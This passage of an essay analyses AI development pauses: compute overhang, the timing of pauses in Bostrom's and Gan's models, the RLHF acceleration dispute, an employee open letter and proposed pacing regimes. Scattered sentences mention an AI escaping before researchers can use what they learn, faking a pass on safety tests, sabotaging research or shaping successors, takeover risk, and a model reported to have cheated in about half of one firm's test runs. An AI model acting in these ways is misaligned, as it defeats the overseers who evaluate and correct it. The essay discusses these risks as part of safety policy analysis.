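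Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this fall. Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls about six times more slowly. A reader of their article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall could be a subsidy rather than technical progress. But to the extent that models do need less computing, the same chips could run many more copies of a model at the end of a pause than at the beginning. This effect should weaken in a long pause, because the cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later, and no new levels would appear during a complete pause.

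### Do better algorithms need large experiments?

Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help much more in large training runs than in small ones, where they help little. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In his hypothetical numbers, it makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs might well discard it.

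Davidson asked whether AI could improve itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips, which is close to the situation of researchers during a pause. He imagines a company that uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and three times as many in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tested them at the 2025 scale, it would have measured a gain of only 2.5 times. The remaining gain appeared because the run was larger.

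He thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. The difference would matter more if a two-year pause ended with a much larger run. Researchers would have found fewer good ideas during the pause, but those ideas might work much better in the first large run than small experiments had suggested. Scale-dependence therefore slows progress during a pause and makes the jump afterwards harder to predict.

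The size of the jump after a pause also depends on which type of training the pause covers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. If a pause covered only pretraining, models would keep improving through reinforcement learning. The overhang would be smaller, but only because the pause had prevented less progress.

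A fixed limit on computing power would have a similar weakness. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations next year could match one of 6 × 10²⁶ today. After Kaplan published his figures, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that they were bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's figure covered most of its models and that its strongest ones had probably used more.

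### Making the jump smaller

One reply to the overhang argument is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models. If computing power doubled once a year instead of twice during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards would have four times as much as before, instead of 16 times. But it isn't clear that companies would buy many fewer chips. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, they would use all their computing power to serve customers, so they would still earn money and want more chips. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. The reply works better for a ban that made AI unprofitable than for a pause in training.

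Governments could also stage the restart by requiring developers to test each level before going on to the next. In the 64-unit example, suppose that after a two-year pause developers start with a two-unit model and may then double the computing power every three months, twice the usual pace. They would reach 64 units after 15 months, only three months later than without a pause, but with experience of every step. At the usual pace of one doubling every six months, they would need 30 months and reach 64 units 18 months later than without a pause. A staged restart prevents the leap at any pace, but it has to be fairly slow to preserve most of the time gained by the pause.

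Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed setting the size of the steps through common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks.

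Equal drops in loss may not bring equal gains in ability either. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have shown no comparable acceleration. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do.

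The hardest part of a staged restart is getting everyone to keep to it. The longer a pause lasts, the more a country gains by breaking it, because it can use the whole overhang at once. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. To discourage violations, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put the chips themselves at risk. It considers this less important for a pause within one country.

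Companies could also use the spare computing power for safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that 70% of a company's computing power might go to outside customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to capability research. Since it is hard to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with some exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then give the improvements to its competitors. The project still assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% of computing power into capability research would.

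To stop companies from stockpiling data, the project would forbid them to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It thinks auditors with extensive access inside the companies could check compliance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic expects the figures to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace. Such figures would help outsiders see whether spare computing power was going to safety.

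A slowdown creates less overhang than a complete stop. If developers moved at half speed for two years, they would be training four-unit models when 16 units were available. If the slowdown then ended suddenly, they could make a fourfold jump, compared with a 16-fold jump after a complete stop, and they would already have seen models of up to four units. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers a slowdown and calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

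*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. At the combined rates in the table, a six-week delay would add an overhang of about 1.4 times, compared with 16 times after a year. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore a weak objection to a delay of weeks, but anyone who proposes a pause of a year or more needs a plan for how it will end.

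## Is extra time worth more early or late?

The value of a month's delay depends on when it happens, because timing determines what researchers can study and how dangerous the existing AI systems are. Studying a weak model for a month is fairly safe but may teach researchers little about superintelligence. Studying a nearly finished superintelligence for a month may teach them much more, but it could escape before they can use what they learn.

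### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom's simpler models assume that safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year. His multiphase model lets the rate change. In Phase 1, before anybody can build AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he expects moderate progress. In Phase 2, AGI exists but isn't widely deployed, so researchers can test it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with their work, as Anthropic has already tried with weaker models. He expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

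This is one of his scenarios, in which AGI is five years away:

| Phase | Length | Remaining risk removed per year | Remaining risk removed over the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| 2a: first work on the finished system | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| 2b: fast progress continues | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| 2c: the easy problems are gone | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| 2d: slow, fundamental research | No end | 2% | |

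At the assumed rates, researchers achieve more in the first 3.6 months with the finished system than in the five years before it. The idea is plausible, but the rates are not based on measurements.

Bostrom uses these rates to calculate how long to pause once AGI exists. He again counts only people alive today, and assumes a 3% discount rate, moderate risk aversion and life twice as good after a successful launch. The next table covers his scenarios with 5% progress a year in Phases 1 and 2c.

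| Risk of launching AGI today | AGI is available now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Most of the pauses are short, and many last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed phases end at those points and progress suddenly slows. If the burst lasted two years instead of 1.3, many of the best pauses would be longer.

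Bostrom then considers a case in which people can hurry through Phase 1. If AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan in his model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, because hurrying gets researchers to the productive phase sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks the final pause may be easier to control than the date of AGI, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment.

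But in this example, hurrying through Phase 1 raises the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, with the same pause afterward. For people alive today, launching five years sooner is worth the extra six points, because fewer of them die while waiting. Hurrying still lowers humanity's chance of survival from 79% to 74%, because with a background risk of 0.1% a year, five more years of waiting would add only about half a point of risk.

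Whether the best pause is short also depends on whom one counts. If AGI were available now with a 20% risk, the best pause under the timing rule for humanity's survival would be 33 years instead of 1.3. At a 50% risk, it would be 78 years. These pauses fall to 1.3 and 6.3 years only if the background risk is much higher, such as 1% a year. In a reply to a critic, Bostrom wrote that he had "(lamely)" set aside the question of which timing minimises existential risk, so his case for a brief pause can't simply be carried over to it.

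His point about the burst does apply here. Starting from a 20% risk, the first 1.3 years of the pause halve it to about 10%, and halving it again takes another 32 years. If only one year of delay is possible, his assumptions favour taking it right after AGI arrives.

### Launching when the tests look good

Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and its risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk usually fails, but one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. The tests can therefore identify very dangerous systems but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

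Even such weak tests help. In the scenario with AGI five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch earlier when a system keeps passing. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. He acknowledges that such a rule works only if decision-makers are willing to wait when a system fails. The rule also requires that the system can't fake a pass.

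### Danger before the final system

In Bostrom's multiphase model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study an undeployed AGI for years. He recognises that this may be too optimistic. Systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones or push countries towards war. In the scenario with AGI five years away and a 20% risk, the best pause would fall from 9.4 months to 3.6 if such dangers doubled the yearly death rate during the pause.

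*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, includes danger from the AI itself throughout development. At any moment,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S).

Here the state hazard is the risk from operating the current model, and the step hazard is the risk from advancing to a stronger one. The step hazard matters more when capabilities are rising quickly. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves their total. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the state hazard remains.

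In the scenario, the 18-month transition to AI that surpasses the best human experts carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this to 40%. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1.386), or 25%. To reach 40%, Gan has to assume that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, 35.6% of the original hazard is left, or 0.493. Operating the first model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

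An early pause adds little danger (0.018) because the first model is much less dangerous than the later ones. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when capabilities rise fastest. What researchers learn during an early pause protects everybody for the rest of the transition.

A later pause adds more cumulative hazard and removes less. At the start, a month's pause adds about 0.002 and removes 0.119. At month 15, it adds 0.051 and removes 0.090. From about month 16, pausing does more harm than good, because the current model is so dangerous to keep running and little hazard is left to prevent. These figures assume that safety research continues at its usual pace. If the company also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, pausing helps until almost month 17.

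### How long must researchers learn?

Gan also asks how much safety knowledge the final model would need if a regulator limited the danger in every month. The scenario sets this limit at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Researchers therefore need

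S = ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05,

which means halving the hazard almost six times.

Ordinary safety research, with 5% of a company's computing power, adds 0.086 to S each month. Using all the computing power multiplies the rate by only 2.74, because the scenario assumes diminishing returns. The fastest possible rate is therefore about 0.236 a month, and the minimum learning time is

4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

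The AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up allows a delay of about a year, which gives researchers 18 + 12 = 30 months. They need 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, but 34 months, which is too long, if it is half as productive. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value, no plan can keep to both the hazard limit and the deadline.

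Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that researchers devote all the computing power to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the final model. A 57% requirement is also hard to meet when guesses about the value of extra time differ by a factor of fifty or more.

### Learning first

Gan shows that a company can come fairly close to this minimum by learning first and then resuming development. For the first 12 months, it puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its AI. It then follows its original 18-month development schedule, a year late.

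Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. At full speed, it would have used half of its original computing power for capability research. It can now develop AI at the same speed with an eighth of its current computing power, and it uses the other seven-eighths for safety research. The extra computing power that could have produced a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause instead goes to making each new model safer.

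This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At that threshold, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2%. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, the paper doesn't establish whether some other plan would work.

Under the plan, customers get 13% less value from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months and then benefit from much more powerful AI. A company might not survive two and a half years without paying customers, and the model doesn't include this risk.

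If the regulator knows that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with a smaller loss of services is possible. The company learns for 7.5 months, then uses 21% of its computing power for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. This reduces services over five years by 4.1% and also leaves an 8% risk. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore reduce the services lost to safety, as well as showing whether the plan can work at all.

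### What if the risk is lower?

The 75% and 40% figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The 40% figure was for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits that risk. Gan represents this system as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and calls that a modelling assumption.

The paper reruns the scenario with much lower starting risks, assuming that the pause removes the same proportion of the hazard each time. Applying that proportion gives these results:

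| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | After a 12-month pause at the start | Limit on monthly hazard | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.0492 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.0102 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.0037 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.0018 | 0.57 |

The lowest productivity stays at 0.57 because the hazard limit falls in step with the danger. The productivity needed for learning first also stays the same, at 0.69. So the reruns show that the argument doesn't require a 75% risk, but they don't test the judgment that a year of research removes nearly two-thirds of the hazard.

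An early pause can be worthwhile even if that judgment is far too optimistic. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 5% and safety research is a tenth as productive as in the scenario. By the same formula, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by about 0.4 percentage points, several times the 0.1 points of background risk that a year of waiting adds at Ord's rate.

### When research achieves nothing

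If safety research produces no knowledge, pausing and then resuming the same development path only adds exposure to risk. Operating the first model for another 12 months adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. The same pause at month 15 would raise it to about 86%, because the company would spend the year operating a much more dangerous model.

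The result changes if computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company uses it to develop AI faster afterwards. The company then spends less time operating each of the later, more dangerous models. According to Gan, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even though researchers learn nothing. A pause at month 15 still raises it by almost eight percentage points.

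This benefit could easily be lost, because advances may be more dangerous when they come close together. A pause is much easier to justify by what researchers will learn than by how quickly the company will catch up afterward.

### When is a later pause better?

Gan's results conflict less with Bostrom's advice to pause late than they seem to, because "early" means something different in the two papers. Gan's 18 months begin when AI can already automate software engineering, so even a pause at the start of that period comes late in the history of AI and gives researchers powerful systems to study. Gan's model still gives a strong reason to stop before those systems become dangerous to operate.

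Gan also tests two reasons for waiting longer. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and knowledge from weaker models may not fully apply to stronger ones. In the next table, the company pauses for 12 months and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, which roughly doubles the speed of safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
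|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both reasons apply, and then it lowers the risk by three points. Even then, the best moment comes before AI has covered a fifth of the distance to the final system on the model's capability scale, so the scenario doesn't support waiting until the last few months. A large enough burst of progress at the end, like the one Bostrom expects, could change this, but the paper's threefold rise is too small.

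A late pause also can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose AI development carries 20 points of risk, five from before the final system and 15 from the final system. An early pause removes 30% of all the risk, which leaves 14 points. Researchers learn twice as much from a late pause, so it removes 60% of the remaining 15 points. That leaves 5 + 6 = 11 points, so the late pause is still better in this example.

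Now suppose that 12 of the 20 points come before the final system. The early pause still leaves 14 points, but the late one leaves 12 + 3.2, or about 15. With these numbers, the early pause is better whenever more than half the danger comes before the final system. The example understates the risk of the late pause because it ignores the danger of operating the nearly finished system while researchers study it.

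### Will anyone stop at the last moment?

A late pause is useful only if company leaders and politicians go through with it. Bostrom hopes that they will think more carefully about strategy once AGI exists. They may, but they will also have more to gain from launching it. A company with a finished AGI might expect enormous profits, and its government might expect a decisive advantage over other countries.

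Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But leads are only a few months long. A four-month lead would cover the first burst of progress in his model, which lasts 3.6 months, but not the year of fast progress after it. If all American companies paused, they would have an estimated year before China caught up, which would cover most of the two periods combined.

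The brief recent delays by OpenAI and Anthropic are only weak evidence that anyone would hold back a finished AGI for more than a year, because that would be a much larger sacrifice.

In the invented example with most of the danger at the end, the late pause removes nine points of risk and the early one removes six. The late pause is therefore the better choice only if it is more than two-thirds as likely to happen as the early one. If the early pause has a 60% chance of happening, the late one must have more than a 40% chance.

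Choosing the last safe moment to pause would also be difficult. In Gan's scenario, AI makes half of its total progress in roughly the last three months, and an ordinary pause stops being beneficial about two months before the end. People who waited until the danger was unmistakable could easily start the pause too late.

On the other hand, Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. People may also stop trusting those who gave warnings if the warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows.

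That is a real drawback, but it has to be large to outweigh the benefit of an early pause. In the same example, suppose that a late pause has a 60% chance, and that an early pause would cut this to 30%. Without an early pause, the expected risk is 20 − 0.6 × 9, or 14.6 points. With an early pause and a 30% chance of a late one, it is about 12. The early pause is worse only if a late one would otherwise be very likely and the early one makes it much less likely.

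## Can unsafe AI be slowed without slowing safety research?

A pause works best if capability research stops while safety research continues. In the two-clock model, slowing only unsafe AI made it less likely to arrive before safe AI, but slowing both equally did not. Besides hurrying or waiting, developers can therefore speed up safety research relative to capability research.

### Choosing the order of inventions

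Bostrom named the general idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

He reached this idea by thinking about the limits of bans. He argued that probably nobody can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach could be fatal if the ban covers tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first, than over whether they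 are developed at all.

In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, so both the exposure version of the argument and the main answer to it come from that passage. If superintelligence counts as a single technology, the principle may favour getting it early, but if safe design and raw capability count as two, it favours speeding up the first and slowing the second.

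Bostrom repeated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his 2014 book, presents it as relevant to whether decision-makers should slow the development of machine superintelligence.

His doubts about bans apply less to AI than they might seem to. In 2002 he made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories, and today's frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Carlsmith points out that the supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, which use extremely expensive equipment. Laws and public opinion can also change AI's commercial potential, because they affect what a company can sell.

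### When safety research speeds up AI

Speeding up safety research helps only if it speeds up safe AI more than unsafe AI. Suppose unsafe AI has a 40% chance of coming first, and a safety project then makes safe AI arrive at a 20% higher rate and unsafe AI at a 10% higher rate. The chance that unsafe AI comes first falls to 38%. If the project instead raises the rate for safe AI by 10% and for unsafe AI by 20%, that chance rises to 42%.

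The best-known dispute about this question is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method as a step towards AI that does what people want. RLHF also made language models much more useful, which helped companies turn them into popular products.

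*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, criticises Christiano's defence of work on RLHF. Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would at best create an overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress is slower at first but faster later. Conjecture replied that AI progress is exponential, so a small increase early on has large effects later and could bring the first lethal AGI significantly sooner. It added that if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

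Conjecture's point about exponential growth needs a qualification. If capability doubles every year, a single 10% improvement makes every later level arrive about seven weeks sooner, whether the improvement comes early or late. Early work does more harm than late work if it raises the growth rate itself, for example by attracting investors. If growth became 10% faster, a dangerous level that was ten years away would arrive 11 months sooner. RLHF may well have had this effect, since successful chatbots helped pay for the enormous growth in computing power.

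The argument that small accelerations add up is simpler and stronger. If 50 research teams each accept that their work will bring the deadline forward by a week, together they bring it forward by almost a year.

Christiano's argument depends on how much more useful research time becomes as models get stronger. Suppose RLHF takes away a year of safety research with weak models but adds six months with stronger ones, because capabilities later rise less suddenly. The gain equals the loss if a month with the stronger models is as useful as two with the weaker ones. At the rates Bostrom assumed for work before AGI and just after it, a late month would be worth more than 20 early ones, so the gain would far exceed the loss. If researchers instead need to complete a long chain of theoretical work, as Soares believes, they have lost six months overall.

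Nobody has measured these effects, and it is unclear how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. But the dispute does show that a project doesn't necessarily make the world safer just because it is called safety research.

### A letter asking for brakes

Safety researchers can't avoid this problem entirely, so many people now want a way to slow capability research directly. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the full text and reports 1,224 signatures.

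The signatories write that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

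In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes a letter whose signatories request help building tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is now. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki.

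According to a count thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of publication, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the company sizes came from LinkedIn. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing, which matters because its Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs. If careful companies are the most willing to accept restraint, a voluntary scheme could slow them more than less careful ones.

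Soares thought the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. The signatories say only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", and he replied that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories want time for, could restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

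### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project spent most of the following week working out how the US government could do what the letter describes. It calls its proposals tentative. It would start with the simplest and move on to harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

| Option | What it slows | Safety research that continues | What auditors must check | When it ends |
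|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | In the simplest version, none that needs the companies' own chips | That all computing power in use serves outside customers | When a more flexible option is ready |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Capability research, which gets about 5% | Published research, which gets 25% | How companies use their chips, and whether they publish the safety work | No fixed end, but the government adjusts the shares |
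| Older models for AI research | The automation of AI research | Ideally all of it | Which models take part in AI research | No fixed end, but each model becomes usable after about nine months |
| Monthly risk cap | Anything that puts a company above the limit | All of it, if it stays within the limit | Each company's risk of causing a catastrophe | No fixed end, but companies may advance while they stay below the limit |

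The temporary pause is easy to enforce, but it would also restrict safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the simplest version makes companies leave idle any chips that aren't serving customers. Outside researchers could still pay to study existing models, and people could work on theory, but companies couldn't run large safety experiments. The project would like to allow some safety research during the pause if regulators could find a way.

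Minimum shares of computing power would change the balance much more directly. Suppose a company now spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. Under the new shares, safety gets 25% and capability research gets 5%, plus benefits from the safety work that the project treats as worth another 5%, for an effective total of 10%. By Parrack's square-root rule, capability research would slow to 45% of its old speed, and safety research would become 2.2 times as fast. In the two-clock model, the chance that unsafe AI comes first would fall from 40% to 12%. If safety research got no faster because it needed new ideas rather than more chips, the chance would still fall to 23%.

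The rule that companies must publish their safety work may lead them to keep their best code out of safety experiments so that it doesn't leak, which makes the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publishing rule, such as for code that would reveal a model's design.

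The effect of a rule that companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research would depend on how fast AI was improving. If a model's usefulness as a researcher doubled every 14 months, a nine-month-old model would be about two-thirds as useful as the newest one. If it doubled every three months, as Jaffe and Sherburn found recently for the efficiency of choosing experiments, the older model would be only an eighth as useful. The rule would therefore have the largest effect when progress is most dangerous, and little effect if people who doubt a rapid acceleration are right. It would also delay the time when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as helping with AI research.

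The project's preferred option in principle is the monthly risk cap. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would limit that risk. A company could stay within the limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its models more closely, or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A general slowdown would give companies much less reason to do these things.

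The project's example limit allows three leading companies an average risk of roughly 1% a month each, which is very high. By comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. At 1% a month each, the three companies would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and a 60% chance within 30. A monthly cap therefore has to become stricter if development takes longer, or slowing down could increase the total risk.

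The cap is aimed most directly at existential risk, but it is also the easiest of the four to abuse. Nobody knows how to estimate these risks accurately, and companies would press assessors for lower numbers. A government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A share of computing power is easier to check and applies to everyone equally.

All members of the project are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin now, but even those who would wait want trials to start immediately, because inspectors and companies need practice.

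### Slowing only when a danger appears

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a more conditional form of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety research, to protecting society against AI misuse, or to helping more people use existing AI.

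Nothing would slow until a company crossed a threshold, and even then other AI research could continue. Restraint on an activity would end once researchers had made it safe enough to resume. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today, but it wants to avoid daily or weekly jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

IFP sets five conditions for government action. Such action should target only serious and irreversible harms, and slow the use of existing AI as little as possible. It should also impose little burden or be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. The condition about careful companies and countries directly addresses the rivalry version of the argument.

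IFP leaves the difficult part, choosing the thresholds, to later analysis. It found evidence that companies are automating more AI research, but it thinks the case for the risks and for pacing rests more on qualitative arguments. If improvements began arriving weekly, officials might have no time to study them before deciding what to do.

IFP therefore focuses on preparation. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI, and a demonstration data centre whose activities inspectors could fully verify. These preparations don't slow AI development or safety research, and they could make several of the other proposals easier to enforce.

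### Agreements between countries

If only the United States slowed down, the world might gain only about a year. The AI Futures Project's more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, therefore begins with an international agreement, which might gain years or even decades. The agreement would control the pace of AI development in all participating countries while safety research continued. The plan also calls for making all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to detect and let more people work on safety.

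Countries trust each other less than companies trust their own government, so the checks would have to be stricter. Engineers could modify data centres so that they run existing models but can't train new ones, and devices on the data centres' networks could check how operators used the chips. Inspectors would also have to look for chips outside the agreement, called "dark compute". Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips. Development could speed up again when assessors found it safe enough, so the agreement wouldn't need a single date for lifting all restraints.

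Yudkowsky and Soares want a much stricter treaty. As Bostrom summarises it, nations would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. In the meantime, they would try to make people more intelligent so that smarter researchers could solve alignment.

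This would stop much of today's alignment research along with capability research. That makes sense if current researchers have almost no chance of succeeding, but it gives up the benefits of a pause that stops only capability research. Carlsmith expects the whole plan, from developing the enhancements to waiting for the enhanced people to do their research, to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers could produce much faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is far off.

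Carlsmith also describes a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress. Both governments would join voluntarily. Because the treaty is designed only to halt progress, safety research and later approval of new systems would need separate arrangements.

He prefers a system in which safety research continues and developers must meet a standard before each new stage, with no single moment when the problem counts as solved. He accepts that this may be too complicated to set up at first. If AI were dangerous enough, a simple halt could be worthwhile even without a plan for ending it.

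### Can inspectors see what matters?

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could match the developer's paused AI in just over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. At the faster rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the first project would need only about 15 months.

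A hidden project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly, because it would have fewer chips for experiments. If a tenth of the computing power meant about a third of the usual research speed, the world would have around four years even at the faster rate. That would be enough time for a lot of safety research, but not for raising a generation of smarter scientists.

States have hidden large research programmes before. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban. Detecting secret work on algorithms could require surveillance that he thinks would be frightening in itself. He concludes that an agreement focused on chips could probably hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could hold for decades.

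Approving new AI under an international agreement may be even harder than stopping it. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without giving them to competitors, as aviation officials do when they certify aircraft. An international agency would probably employ people from both the United States and China. If it had to study an American model's design before approving the model, the American government might assume that China would soon have the design and could use it in any hidden project.

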